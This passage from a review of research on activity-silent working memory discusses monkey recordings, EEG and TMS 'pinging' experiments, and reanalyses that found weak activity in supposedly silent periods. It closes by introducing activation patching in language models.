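Stokes builds a broader framework on the same idea, called dynamic coding. He distinguishes a network's activity state, which electrodes record, from its hidden state, which is everything that determines how it will respond to the next input, including temporary changes in its synapses. Each burst of activity alters the hidden state, which in turn alters the response to the next input. In this framework, working memory is more like a temporary change in the circuit than a sustained pattern of activity. When the test stimulus arrives, the altered circuit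 responds differently to a match and a mismatch, so no comparison with a stored copy is needed.

The framework also predicts that decoding can fail while neurons are still firing. Because the hidden state keeps changing, the same item may produce different firing patterns at different times. A classifier trained shortly after the cue can fail a second later, even though one trained at that later time succeeds. Stokes and colleagues had found this in monkeys doing a memory task with pairs of pictures. They could still decode the remembered item during the delay, but not from a simple continuation of the pattern that the cue had evoked.

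### Neurons that lose the cue for a moment

Testing the synaptic theory requires recordings from many neurons at once. Researchers infer a connection between two neurons when one tends to fire just after the other, and Stokes notes that only 1–2% of recorded pairs show such a link. Averaging over trials can also make a neuron's firing look continuous when it stops at a different moment on each trial.

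In *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024) dealt with both problems by using Neuropixels probes, thin silicon shafts with hundreds of recording sites. They recorded 8,225 units (single neurons or small clusters that software could not separate) from the prefrontal cortex of three monkeys in 25 sessions, about 329 units at a time. A cue appeared for 50 milliseconds at one of eight locations, and after a delay of about 1.5 seconds the monkey looked towards the remembered location. At each time point, a linear classifier used the firing rates to distinguish the cued location from the opposite one.

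On average, the classifier beat chance throughout the delay, with accuracies between 59% and 89% depending on the session. On single trials, its confidence in the right answer repeatedly fell to chance and recovered. In 19 of the 25 sessions, a model with two levels of confidence fitted better than a model with one. Panichello and colleagues called the periods of significant confidence On states and the periods near chance Off states. On states lasted 192 milliseconds on average, and Off states lasted 146.

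They used half of the units to label the states and examined the other half, because it would be circular to choose periods in which a classifier failed and then find no information in them. In On states, the cue's location explained 8.2% of the variance in these other units' firing rates. In Off states it explained 0.7%, and the units' average rate was statistically indistinguishable from its level before the cue. A classifier trained and tested only on Off states did not reliably beat chance, which is evidence against a second code in the firing rates. Classifiers trained on the first response to the cue worked across the whole delay, so the drifting code expected under dynamic coding is not a likely explanation.

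The timing of spikes still depended on the cue. Panichello and colleagues checked about 52,000 pairs of units per session and found that in 1.4% of them, one unit tended to fire within 10 milliseconds of the other. During Off states, more of these links appeared for one cue but not another than in shuffled data. Pairs in which both units had responded to a cue when it appeared were linked 2.5 times as often as expected during the memory of that cue, which fits the idea that firing together had strengthened their connections.

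The synaptic interpretation calls for caution. The links are calculated from spikes, so the spikes in Off states still carry information about the cue, just not in their firing rates. The links also emerge from pooling many trials, and it is unclear whether the rest of the brain could use them in a single 146-millisecond gap. Finally, the links did not differ significantly between cues during On states, when synapses should also be strengthened under the theory. The test may have missed a real difference, but the result fits the theory poorly.

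Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, tested whether neurons fall silent together. They recorded 2,297 single neurons and 837 multi-neuron clusters from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys in 13 sessions of a similar task. When they pooled all the neurons at a site, firing stayed elevated on single trials. In one example with 253 units, firing was significantly above its earlier level in 57 of 60 successive 50-millisecond bins for the site's preferred location, but in only one bin for another location. An experimenter who had tested only one arbitrary location could easily have concluded that the site had no persistent activity.

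They also looked for shared silences by measuring the longest gap between spikes in groups of at least five neurons with the same preferred location. Inserting shared silences of 100 milliseconds into simulated data weakened the usual relation between a group's firing rate and its longest gap, so the method could detect them. The real recordings did not show this weakening. If anything, firing was more regular than in shuffled data, as if different neurons fired at different times to cover the delay.

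Yet the decodable information still came and went. When Mozumder and colleagues labelled On and Off states much as the earlier study had, the neurons' preference for particular locations was 78% weaker in Off states. Neurons can therefore keep firing during an Off state while their firing carries less information about the cue. In further sessions, they recorded the prefrontal cortex together with the parietal cortex, which is further back and also takes part in working memory. During prefrontal Off states, location preferences in the parietal cortex weakened by 30%. During parietal Off states, prefrontal preferences weakened by only 12%. So when one site lost the location, the other mostly kept it. It is therefore plausible that the memory persists in the firing of neurons that the probe did not reach, which would be a simpler explanation of the Off states. Mozumder and colleagues favour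 distributed firing as the main store, though they think short-term synaptic changes may help to bridge the lapses.

In all three of Panichello and colleagues' monkeys, the state at the end of the delay predicted accuracy and reaction time. In the later study, its link with reaction time was weak and significant only in the prefrontal cortex. If information that a decoder can't read is also harder for the brain to use, the best time to look for it is just before the system acts on it.

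### Long-term memory as the hiding place

Temporary changes to synapses would fade before the twelve-second delay ended, so people might instead store a set-aside item as an ordinary episodic memory, like the memory of what they had for breakfast, and retrieve it when they need it. Beukers and colleagues (2021), in *Is Activity Silent Working Memory Simply Episodic Memory?*, and Oberauer and Awh (2022), in *Is There an Activity-silent Working Memory?*, argue along these lines. Long-term memories also consist of changes to synapses, so on this account too, an item can be missing from ongoing activity and still be remembered. The two accounts differ on whether working memory has its own silent store.

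Lewis-Peacock and colleagues had considered something similar. In some models of recall, studying an item links it to its context, and recalling the context revives the item. Episodic and working memory do interact. *Refresh my memory* (Hoskin, Bornstein and colleagues, 2018) reports that reactivated episodic memories intrude on what people are holding in working memory.

A long-term memory should survive a delay that would erase a temporary synaptic trace, so testing recall after a delay can help separate the two accounts. In *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory*, Pougeon, Belletier and colleagues (2026) gave 20 students series of about seven letters. After each letter, the students spent six seconds judging whether digits were odd or even as fast as they could, which left almost no attention for the letters. They then recalled an average of 1.05 letters in the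 right position, and 0.48 after a further minute of counting backwards. In a second experiment, another 20 students also repeated syllables aloud to stop them rehearsing. They recalled 0.95 letters after the digit task and 0.62 after the extra minute. About half to two-thirds of the letters that students could recall after the digit task were therefore in a store that lasts at least a minute.

But the students had lost 85% of the letters in the roughly 40 seconds of the digit task, and only about half of the remainder in the following minute. Pougeon and colleagues argue that if unattended items routinely passed into long-term memory, more of them should have survived the digit task, and that a short-lived synaptic trace fits the rapid loss better. This is a good argument against long-term memory as the general store for unattended items, but it is weaker for the imaging experiments, in which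 people had to set aside only one item, because about one item survived here. The long-term account still seems a poor fit for the monkeys' Off states, which lasted about a seventh of a second and could occur several times in one delay.

### What recording alone cannot settle

Stokes, Muhle-Karbe and Myers (2020), in *Theoretical distinction between functional states in working memory*, warn against equating items that people have set aside with items that are silent. To preserve a set-aside item without letting it interfere with the current task, the brain could move it to another area, hold it in the same neurons in a pattern unrelated to the one for attended items, keep the original pattern at a lower strength, or store it in temporary connections. A classifier trained on attended items could miss the item in any of these cases. According to later reanalyses, some supposedly silent items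 were weakly active in their original pattern. Set-aside information can also involve plenty of firing. In movement planning, for example, the premotor cortex can hold a planned movement in an active pattern that has no effect on the motor cortex until it is time to move.

Decoding an item from an fMRI scan also does not prove that persistent firing stored it. Stokes and colleagues point out that strengthened synapses might shape neurons' spontaneous activity enough to produce a readable fMRI pattern.

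In several of these experiments, an item that could not be decoded from one signal could be decoded from another. Kandemir and colleagues could not decode the colours from raw EEG voltages, but they could decode one of them from the alpha rhythm. In monkeys, the cue disappeared from firing rates but not from spike timing, or it disappeared more from one brain area than from another. More trials would make each null result more precise, but only for the signal recorded. None of these instruments measures the strength of synapses. To read an item stored in synapses, an experimenter has to disturb the network and decode its response, which is the purpose of pinging.

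## Impulse experiments that bring hidden memories into view

A ship's sonar sends out a pulse of sound, and the echo shows the shape of the seabed. Impulse perturbation, or pinging, applies the same idea to a network that is holding something in memory. During the delay, the experimenter presents a fixed stimulus that has nothing to do with the task, such as a bright pattern, and records the response. That response depends on the stimulus and on the state of the network when the stimulus arrives:

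response = f(stimulus, state) + noise

The ping stimulus is the same on every trial, so it carries no information about the remembered item. If a decoder can predict the item from the response, the information must have come from the network's state just before the ping, because by the data processing inequality the response can't carry more information about the item than that state did. A reliable positive result therefore shows that the network held the information, even if a decoder found nothing in the recording from that moment. It doesn't show whether the information was in the strength of synapses or in ongoing activity too weak to decode. Both are part of the state, and researchers disagree about which of them a ping makes readable.

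Suppose a circuit has two neurons. Item A makes the first one fire, item B makes the second one fire, and a neuron that has fired responds half as strongly as usual for the next few seconds. During the delay both neurons are quiet, so the recording is (0, 0) whichever item is stored. A ping that drives both neurons equally then produces (1, 2) after item A and (2, 1) after item B. A decoder trained on these responses identifies the item every time, but one trained on the original responses is always wrong, because it learned that more activity in the first neuron means item A.

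### From monkeys to scalp recordings

The method grew out of an experiment on monkeys. Stokes describes how the same neutral stimulus, shown during a memory delay, set off different patterns in the prefrontal cortex depending on what the monkeys were remembering. Wolff, Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography*, then used EEG to try the method on 24 people. Each person saw a grating, a disc of parallel stripes, for a fifth of a second and had to remember the angle of the stripes. On half of the trials, a high-contrast bull's-eye, which they had been told to ignore, followed about 1.2 seconds later.

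The angle could be decoded well at first, but the decoder's performance then fell almost to chance. The angle was decodable from 140 to 408 milliseconds after the bull's-eye appeared, and again from 424 to 508. Because performance had still been slightly above chance just before the bull's-eye, Wolff and colleagues also tested whether it rose above that earlier level, and found that it did during two shorter periods.

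The rise in decoding could also have come from people recalling the angle to prepare for the memory test, which came at this point on the other half of the trials. To check, the experimenters had shown the bull's-eye at one of two times, 60 milliseconds apart. The rise shifted by about 60 milliseconds too, which is hard to explain by preparation. But each trial had only one grating, so the response could have reflected an after-effect of seeing it rather than a memory of it.

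### Remembered, set aside and discarded items

*Dynamic hidden states underlying working memory guided behaviour* (Wolff, Jochim and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments that separated memory from after-effects by showing people two gratings and then telling them which one to forget. In the first experiment, 30 people completed 1,344 trials each. The two gratings appeared side by side for 250 milliseconds. After 800 milliseconds, an arrow pointed to the side of the grating to remember. Three bull's-eyes appeared 900 milliseconds after the arrow vanished and stayed for 100 milliseconds. Finally, people saw a new grating and judged whether it was rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from the remembered one.

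The decoder compared the voltages at 17 electrodes on the back of the head with the average voltages on other trials, which it grouped by how far their angle was from the current trial's angle:

score = average over groups of (−distance × cos 2θ)

Here θ is the difference in angle, and the distance measures how different the two voltage patterns are after allowing for noise that the electrodes share. Since cos 2θ is 1 for identical angles and −1 for perpendicular ones, the score is positive when a trial resembles trials with similar angles more than trials with different ones. If the voltage patterns carry no information about the angle, the score averages zero.

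The cued grating was decodable from 148 to 398 milliseconds after the bull's-eyes appeared. The discarded grating was not decodable at any point, and the difference between the two was significant. People had seen both gratings for equally long, so an after-effect of seeing them should have made both decodable.

The second experiment tested whether a ping could make an item decodable again after people had set it aside for later. Nineteen people remembered two gratings and knew which one would be tested first. The grating for the later test was decodable until 542 milliseconds after it appeared, and then decoding fell to chance. The other remained decodable to the end of the 1.2-second recording window. After a ping, both were decodable, the unattended one from 172 to 306 milliseconds. The brain had therefore still held the unattended item when it could not be decoded, but the evidence for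 this item was fairly weak. Averaged over the whole response, its decoding score was only just significant (*p* = 0.045) and was lower than that of the attended item. After the first test, people's responses to a second ping revealed the grating they still needed, but did not reliably reveal the one they had finished with.

A ping might also bring out a trace that the brain never uses, so Wolff and colleagues tested whether decoding predicted performance. They split each person's trials into those with high and low decoding scores. In the first experiment, people were more accurate when the cued grating had a high score, and less accurate when the discarded one did. The higher accuracy for the cued grating seemed to come from more precise memories rather than fewer guesses. Decoding while the gratings were on the screen did not predict accuracy, so poor viewing is an unlikely explanation.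 In the second experiment, accuracy also rose with the score of whichever grating people were attending to at each ping. But the *p*-values for these three positive links lay between 0.038 and 0.043, and a correlation cannot show that the decoded trace produced the answers.

In a third experiment, 20 people did the task with the ping at various times up to half a second before the test, or with no ping at all. Neither the ping nor its timing detectably changed their accuracy. Wolff and colleagues conclude that the visual ping produces a kind of echo of the memory without bringing it back into an active state.

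### Why the original decoder failed

In both the 2015 and the 2017 experiments, decoders trained on the response to the gratings could not read the angle from the response to the ping, and decoders trained on the ping response failed on the grating response. Wolff and colleagues explain that the ping sends a new input through a circuit that the memory has altered, rather than replaying the original activity, so the resulting pattern depends on both the input and the altered circuit. In the two-neuron example, the old decoder's answers are exactly reversed. In the EEG recordings, the decoders did no better than chance, so the relation between the two codes is presumably more complicated than a reversal.

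An experimenter who pinged the brain but kept the old decoder would therefore have wrongly concluded that the memory was gone. The same mistake can happen without a ping when someone trains a decoder in one situation and uses it in another. *Neural mechanisms of learned suppression* (2025) reports that a model of EEG activity tracked a remembered position continuously during a session with only the memory task. In a later session, where the memory task was no longer the only one, the same model's reconstruction returned to baseline.

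A decoder trained on responses to a visible stimulus sometimes also works on responses to a ping. *Dual-format attentional template during preparation in human visual cortex* (2025) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people prepared to pick out a grating with a particular angle. After a visual ping, a decoder trained on people looking at gratings worked in early visual cortex, but not in parietal or prefrontal areas. Responses to pings at different moments may also be easier to compare with one another than with responses to the original stimulus. Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2020) found in *Drifting codes within a stable coding scheme for working memory* that the response to a ping changed over a delay, while the coding scheme for the remembered angle stayed stable. If an old decoder fails after the system's situation has changed, that is weak evidence that the information is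 absent, so the next step is to train a new decoder on the new responses.

### Magnetic pulses

In *Reactivation of Latent Working Memories with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, Rose, LaRocque and colleagues (2016) delivered the impulse directly to the cortex. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil held against the head to produce a brief magnetic pulse, which triggers electrical activity in the tissue below. The task followed the two-cue design of the earlier fMRI experiment on set-aside items, with faces, words and directions of motion as the three categories.

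In the EEG recordings, evidence for the uncued item fell to baseline after the first cue. A single pulse two to three seconds after that cue briefly restored it, with a Bayes factor of 3.64 in favour of a real effect. The score measured how well the classifier distinguished the uncued item's category from the category missing from that trial, so the pulse could not have produced this result by exciting all three categories equally.

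The researchers had used fMRI to find regions that responded preferentially to each category. The effect was larger and lasted longer when the pulse hit the region for the uncued item's category (Bayes factor 4.02) than when it hit another category's region (1.72). In another experiment with different participants, a pulse after the first cue again brought back the uncued item (Bayes factor 9.8). After the second cue, when the uncued item no longer mattered, the evidence favoured no effect (Bayes factor 3.4).

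The decoder identified only the category, so the pulse might have revived a general sense of "faces" rather than the particular face. To test this, Rose and colleagues sometimes presented the uncued item when people were supposed to reject it. People wrongly accepted it more often after a pulse than without one, but only while they might still need it. This suggests that the pulse affected the memory of the item itself. The visual ping, by contrast, had no detectable effect on behaviour.

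The comparison between the two cues was confounded with time. The second pulse came several seconds after the first, and after a test, so the trace might have faded by then. Fulvio and Postle (2020), in *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory*, gave 12 people an extra version of the task with only one cue, which made the uncued item irrelevant straight away. In the original version, an early pulse increased false alarms to the uncued item, with a Bayes factor of 3.39 in favour of an increase. In the one-cue version, a pulse at the same time did not, with a Bayes factor of about 8 against an increase. Relevance therefore seems to matter more than elapsed time. The evidence about the later pulse was uninformative, with a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1, and these results concern behaviour rather than decoding.

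Fulvio and Postle also argue that the effect is evidence against the idea that people move set-aside items into long-term memory, because a pulse to the parietal cortex should not revive a long-term memory. The experiment did not test that assumption.

### Reaching the right circuit

The region effect in the magnetic experiment suggests that an impulse works best when it excites the circuit that holds the item. Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025) tested this with visual pings in *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*. Thirty people remembered the angle of a grating with wide or narrow stripes, then saw a ping in the form of a bull's-eye whose rings either matched the width of the stripes or didn't. The width was irrelevant to the task, but different cells in the visual cortex respond to different widths. The angle was easier to decode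 after a matching bull's-eye. After a mismatching one, the moment-by-moment analysis found nothing significant, and the angle could be decoded only by pooling the data from 100 to 400 milliseconds.

An experimenter who had used only the mismatching bull's-eye and only the first analysis would have reported a null result. A larger mismatch can remove the effect altogether. Karabay and colleagues cite an earlier study in which playing sounds made remembered sounds decodable, but not remembered images.

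The method also needs many trials in which the experimenter knows what the person is remembering. Karabay and colleagues ran 2,304 trials per person, and all these EEG results are averages over hundreds or thousands of trials. Pinging can therefore show that a certain kind of content survives a delay, but nobody has used it to read an unknown memory reliably from one response.

With enough trials, pinging can also detect what people have learned gradually. In *Pinging the brain to reveal the hidden attentional priority map using encephalography* (Duncan, van Moorselaar and Theeuwes, 2023), 24 people searched displays of eight shapes for the odd one out. For several blocks at a time, the target appeared in one favoured location on 37.5% of trials, three times the chance rate. People became faster at finding it there, though only 11 of the 24 said they had noticed that one location was more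 common. The researchers flashed a ping between searches on half of the trials. They could decode the favoured location after a ping, but found little or no trace of it at the same point in trials without one.

The favoured location stayed the same for long stretches, so the decoder might have been recognising slow changes in the EEG over the session. As a control, Duncan and colleagues labelled stretches of the experiment that did not share a favoured location and trained the same decoder to tell them apart, but it did no better than chance. Their results suggest that a ping can expose a learned tendency, not only an item someone is deliberately remembering.

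### When a ping finds nothing

The discarded grating in the first 2017 experiment left no detectable trace after the ping, and Wolff and colleagues inferred that the brain had rapidly cleared it. In the colour experiment by Kandemir and colleagues, however, the white disc also brought out the colour people no longer needed, although more weakly than the one they still needed and for less than a tenth of a second. The unneeded colour was also still affecting behaviour, because people's answers were biased away from it. If they had remembered the wrong colour on some trials, their answers should have been biased towards it.

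Kandemir and colleagues suggest that the brain may just stop refreshing an unneeded item and let it fade, and that the earlier experiments may have missed a weak trace. They point to their large number of trials, but 1,536 per person is only 14% more than in 2017. A better decoder doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because Karabay and colleagues applied a newer method to the 2017 recordings and still found only the cued grating. Kandemir and colleagues also propose that colours may leave stronger or more widely distributed traces than angles. If so, a ping's sensitivity depends on the kind of content, and a positive control with colours would not validate a null result for angles.

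A ping can also fail to reveal an item that people remember. In *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance*, Weng, Borst and Akyürek (2026) had 28 people remember two gratings that would be tested in a known order. The first ping came after a delay of either one or three seconds. After one second, it made the grating for the second test briefly decodable. After three seconds it did not, although the result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.060). Yet people later answered 78.8% of the questions about that grating correctly after the longer delay, compared with 80.0% after the shorter one. Once people turned to the second grating after the first test, another ping made it decodable for about 300 milliseconds, even on trials with the longer delay.

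## Reanalyses that found activity in the silent periods

The ping may have missed the grating after three seconds because the remaining trace was too weak for the test. Critics of activity-silent memory make the same point about the delays in which earlier experiments detected no activity carrying the item. A test's statistical power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. When power is low, a null result is likely whether or not neurons are still carrying the item, so it can't show that their activity has stopped. Although pinging produces a positive result, it doesn't avoid this problem, because that result supports a silent store only if the memory was silent before the ping.

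### A recovery without a silent store

Schneegans and Bays (2017), in *Restoration of fMRI Decodability Does Not Imply Latent Working Memory States*, used a simulation to challenge the inference that restored decoding reveals a latent memory store. They started from an fMRI experiment by Thomas Sprague, Edward Ester and John Serences, in which people remembered the locations of a red disc and a blue disc for 16 seconds. On some trials, a colour cue halfway through indicated which disc they would have to report. The reconstruction of that disc's location from the fMRI signal had been getting worse but improved after the cue. The cue contained no information about location, so Sprague and colleagues concluded that the extra information came from a store that fMRI had not detected.

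The simulated network consists of two maps of the visual field, one for red and one for blue, and has no such store. Nearby points on a map excite each other while inhibition spreads more widely, so each disc leaves a peak of activity that sustains itself. The colour cue adds the same input to every point on the matching map, but the existing peak gains most. It grows, suppresses the rest of its map and extinguishes the peak on the other map.

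Schneegans and Bays turned the network's activity into artificial fMRI signals and applied the original reconstruction method. The quality of the reconstruction fell and recovered much as it had in people. The fall was misleading, because the peaks in the network's activity had settled within a second and the slow decline came from the slow blood response. When the researchers removed the excitation between nearby points, no peak lasted after its disc disappeared, and the cue had no effect. In a version with only one disc, the cue improved the reconstruction but the network's average error stayed at 0.41 degrees, so a clearer reconstruction does not necessarily mean a better memory.

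The simulation explains how a weakened signal can recover, but not how a lost one can. Once a peak has collapsed, a uniform input can only create a new peak at a random location. Schneegans and Bays accept that their model therefore cannot easily explain experiments in which decoding fell to chance and then returned. They suggest that those experiments missed weak activity that persisted throughout.

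### More people and more of the brain

Christophel, Iamshchinina and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical specialization for attended versus unattended working memory*, looked for such activity in 87 people, whereas the earlier fMRI experiments on set-aside items had analysed nine and seven people. The task used the same two-cue design, and the items were the angles of two gratings. They analysed the eight seconds between the first cue and the first question, and estimated the brain's response to each angle from these two-item trials rather than from attended items alone.

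In early visual cortex they found the attended angle but no sign of the unattended one (*p* = 0.42). In parietal areas and the frontal eye fields, a region involved in directing gaze, they found both, with no significant difference between them. When they analyzed the parts of the brain that had responded most to seeing the gratings, as an earlier study had done, they detected only the attended angle, although the result for the unattended one was close to significance (*p* = 0.062). Even with 87 people, a search limited to early visual cortex or to the most responsive areas would have suggested that the unattended memory was silent.

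Small samples also weaken null results as evidence of absence. In the parietal areas, the average effect for the unattended item was about 0.35 times the standard deviation across people. If that is the true size, a test on nine people with a 5% false positive rate would detect it about a quarter of the time. A null result would then be only about 1.3 times as likely if the effect were absent as if it were present (0.95/0.75). Christophel and colleagues warn that such estimates don't transfer easily to experiments with other stimuli or designs, so this is only a rough guide to what the earlier studies could have detected.

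The reanalyses also acknowledge that the activity they found might be a by-product of changed synapses rather than the memory store itself. Whether the brain stores the memory in activity or in synapses therefore remains unsettled, but the earlier null results still aren't evidence that the scanner had nothing to detect.

### The pinging recordings, analysed again

The most direct challenge came from *Pinging the brain with visual impulses* (Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte, 2021), which reanalysed the public EEG recordings from the 2017 pinging experiments. It focused on the experiment in which the grating for the later test became undecodable from the voltages until the ping.

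They first replaced the raw voltage with alpha power, the strength of the alpha rhythm, and kept the same decoding code and the same 17 electrodes. They could then decode the angle of the unattended grating during the supposedly silent delay. As a comparison, they analysed the gratings that people in the other 2017 experiment had been told to forget. They could not decode those from alpha power, so the new signal did not make every earlier stimulus decodable.

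They then returned to the raw voltage and tried to increase the test's statistical power. They smoothed the voltage before decoding it, averaged the decoding scores over the last 200 milliseconds before the ping, and pooled the trials from all people and sessions. Decoding of the unattended grating came close to significance (*p* = 0.06), while decoding of the discarded gratings stayed at chance (*p* = 0.48).

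A badly placed electrode or a thick skull may have made the recordings poor in some sessions. To identify the better sessions, Barbosa and colleagues randomly split each session's trials into two halves. They ranked the sessions by how well they could decode the item early in the delay in one half, then measured decoding in the other half, and repeated this 2,000 times. Because the two steps used separate trials, noise that raised a session's rank could not also inflate its result. In the better sessions, the unattended grating was decodable over the delay as a whole (*p* = 0.002) and in the last 250 milliseconds before the ping (*p* = 0.039). The discarded gratings remained undecodable.

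The test of the whole delay is weaker evidence than its *p*-value suggests, because it includes the early period that the researchers used to rank the sessions. The last 250 milliseconds matter more for the claim of silence, and the voltage evidence there is modest. The alpha result is stronger. Barbosa and colleagues also found that decoding rose after the ping only in the better sessions. This fits the idea that a ping amplifies existing activity, but a badly placed electrode could also explain it, since it would hide both the earlier trace and the response to the ping.

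Baseline subtraction, a routine step in preparing EEG data, may also have hidden the memory. EEG voltages drift slowly, so researchers usually subtract each trial's average voltage during a short baseline period. If the brain holds item A as a steady +1 at some electrode and item B as a steady −1, subtracting the voltage recorded just before the ping turns both into 0. A decoder then fails at that moment because of the subtraction, and any later change in the signal can look like a memory returning.

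The 2017 recordings had a second baseline correction of this kind, close to the ping. When Barbosa and colleagues reversed it, they saw no visible rise in decoding after the ping. They also simulated recordings in which the ping reduced noise but did not reactivate any memory. Apparent reactivation was much larger with a baseline close to the ping than with one far from it, which produced barely any.

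The meaning of the alpha signal is less certain. Alpha power often follows where people direct their attention, and participants could have remembered an angle as a location, such as the point on the rim where a stripe ended. Barbosa and colleagues accept this possibility. It would change the explanation of how people did the task, but the recordings would still contain information about the angle during the period that the first analysis treated as silent.

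The same recordings were thus taken as evidence of a silent memory in 2017 and of a weak but active one in 2021. People had kept the grating in memory throughout, since they could still answer questions about it.

### What a ping might do to a weak trace

If the memory was active all along, the ping must have made it easier to decode without reactivating it. Barbosa and colleagues offer two explanations. The simpler one is that the ping reduces noise. A sudden stimulus makes brain activity vary less from trial to trial, so a memory trace of the same strength is easier to detect.

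Suppose an electrode reads on average 1 microvolt higher for one angle than for another, and unrelated activity makes single readings vary with a standard deviation of 4 microvolts. The best threshold identifies the angle on 55% of trials. If a ping cuts the noise by 30%, the reduction that Barbosa and colleagues assumed in their simulation, accuracy rises only to 57%, but an experimenter needs about half as many trials to detect the same trace.

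In the real recordings, variability between trials fell after visual pings. In the 2015 experiment, the trials with the clearest decoding also varied less than the others. Barbosa and colleagues found no significant link between decoding and variability in the 2017 data, possibly because the ping had a weaker effect there.

Barbosa and colleagues' other explanation is that the ping strengthens the trace, much as the colour cue strengthens a peak in Schneegans and Bays's network. They simulated a ring of neurons in which activity sustains itself and synapses don't change. A uniform input sharpened the existing activity and reduced its variability. They then simulated a network that stored the memory in temporary synaptic changes. The same kind of input increased variability, because in a noisy network a fading trace sets off the full memory pattern on some trials and fails to on others.

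The accounts therefore make different predictions:

| What the ping does | Memory before the ping | Variability between trials | Ping that better matches the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces noise | weak activity | falls | no extra benefit if noise falls equally |
| Strengthens activity | weak activity | falls | should improve decoding |
| Restarts activity from synapses | no activity specific to the item | rises | should improve decoding |

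The fall in variability after visual pings fits the first two accounts better than the third. But when Barbosa and colleagues reanalysed recordings of six people from the magnetic-stimulation study by Rose and colleagues, variability rose after a magnetic pulse. Magnetic pulses had also changed people's answers, which visual pings had not. A brief boost to an active memory should have little lasting effect on behaviour, but restarting a silent one should also refresh its synaptic trace. Barbosa and colleagues therefore think that magnetic pulses may really have revived silent memories.

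The rise could instead have come from small movements of the coil, which is hard to hold in exactly the same place from one pulse to the next. Such movements would make the brain's responses vary more. The researchers had already excluded six of 54 sessions because the pulse had produced extreme variance. The difference between the two methods is suggestive, but six people are too few to establish which kind of store the pulses reached.

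Barbosa and colleagues accept that silent traces may exist, but propose looking for them after a memory has stopped being useful, when there should be no active copy to confuse the result. They argue that even then, researchers need positive evidence of a trace, not just a failure to decode the old item. They cite recordings in which neurons that had just held a memory fired more synchronously between trials, although the memory was no longer decodable.

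### Replies from the pinging researchers

The noise account does not easily explain why Karabay and colleagues could decode the angle better after a bull's-eye ping whose rings matched the remembered grating. If pings only reduce background noise, and both kinds reduce it equally, a matching ping should help no more than a mismatching one. Variability fell after both, with no detectable difference between them, and alpha power fell similarly.

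This is good evidence that noise reduction is not the whole explanation, though it depends partly on another null result. Karabay and colleagues averaged variability over all the electrodes, so they could have missed a difference confined to the few that carried the angle. They also acknowledge that a matching ping might work by strengthening persistent activity in the cells tuned to that width. Their experiment supports the view that a ping acts on the network holding the memory, but it doesn't show whether that network was silent beforehand. Their analysis of the voltages could not have shown this, because it subtracted each electrode's recent average to isolate the response to the ping.

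A larger EEG study did find a difference between items in use and items held for later. Muhle-Karbe, Myers and Stokes (2021), in *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory*, pooled two experiments with 43 different people, because they predicted some null results and wanted enough data to detect subtle effects. People remembered the angles of two bars through a block of 16 judgements, which took nearly a minute. Before each judgement, a tone indicated which bar to compare with a new grating. The cued angle was decodable from ongoing activity before the grating appeared, but the other angle was decodable only from the response to the grating, which acted much like a ping.

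Muhle-Karbe and colleagues call the second state "functionally latent", which Stokes and colleagues use to mean that an item is in memory but not currently guiding behaviour, whether or not neurons are firing to maintain it. Decoding of the uncued angle was related to how precisely people remembered it over longer periods, but not to moment-to-moment differences in their decisions. Either a weak active trace or a synaptic one could produce this pattern, so "functionally latent" fits the results better than "silent".

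Weng and colleagues tested the alpha result more directly. If alpha activity maintains memories, it should carry every remembered item for as long as people remember it. With the one-second delay, the results largely agreed with the reanalysis. In the last 600 milliseconds before the ping, they could decode the grating for the second test from both voltage (Bayes factor of 2.8 in favour of a trace) and alpha power (8.3).

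With the three-second delay, that grating could be decoded from alpha power until about 1.7 seconds. In the last 600 milliseconds before the ping, the Bayes factors for a trace over no trace were 0.505 for voltage and 0.586 for alpha power. The grating for the first test, which served as a positive control, had factors of 3.1 for voltage and 21.2 for alpha power in the same period, so the alpha decoder could still detect an attended item. The voltage control was less convincing, because decoding of the attended item was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.05) and its score did not differ significantly from that of the unattended item.

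Bayes factors of 0.505 for voltage and 0.586 for alpha power barely favour absence. The data were 2.0 and 1.7 times as probable without a trace as with one, so someone who started at even odds would end up 66% confident that the voltage contained no trace and 63% confident that alpha power contained none. The two results come from the same recordings, so they can't be combined as if they were independent. Even if they were independent, together they would favour absence by a factor of only 3.4.

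The voltage scores for the unattended grating were slightly above chance, with a one-sided *p*-value of 0.108. The Bayes factor still slightly favoured absence because, as in the fMRI experiment with moving dots, the alternative hypothesis included strong traces. If the alternative were only a suitably weak trace, the same scores would favour presence by a factor of about 2. The experiment also could not easily have produced strong evidence of absence. Under the test's usual default settings, scores from 28 people that averaged exactly zero would favour absence by a factor of only about 5.

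Weng and colleagues conclude that sustained alpha activity reflects priority rather than memory in general, and that the other grating probably entered a quiescent state. The first conclusion has good support, since alpha decoding late in the delay was significantly better for the grating that people needed first. The second is weaker because, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge, the item may have moved into activity that EEG can't detect, for example in a part of the cortex whose folds hide it from the electrodes. They also regard the failed ping after three seconds as "not very diagnostic", because the effect is small and brief even after one second. A purely synaptic memory would also probably have needed refreshing by three seconds.

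People still remembered the second grating after the longer delay, whatever form the memory took. They answered correctly on 78.8% of trials. Because guessing is right 50% of the time, they must have remembered the grating on at least about 58% of trials, and on more if they sometimes made mistakes while remembering it.

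## Intervention experiments on networks that use what probes cannot read

Weng and colleagues could not alter the memory in their experiment to see whether people's answers changed. Researchers can run this kind of test on an artificial network by overwriting any activation during computation. If changing a variable's internal trace changes the output, the network uses that variable, whether or not a probe can read it.

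### Patching and steering

Activation patching takes three runs of a model. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a language model completes with "Paris", and the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves an activation, then runs the second for comparison. In the third run, the experimenter gives the model the second prompt again but replaces its activation at the same layer and position with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks and that later layers used. Repeating the swap at other layers and positions shows where that information affects the answer.

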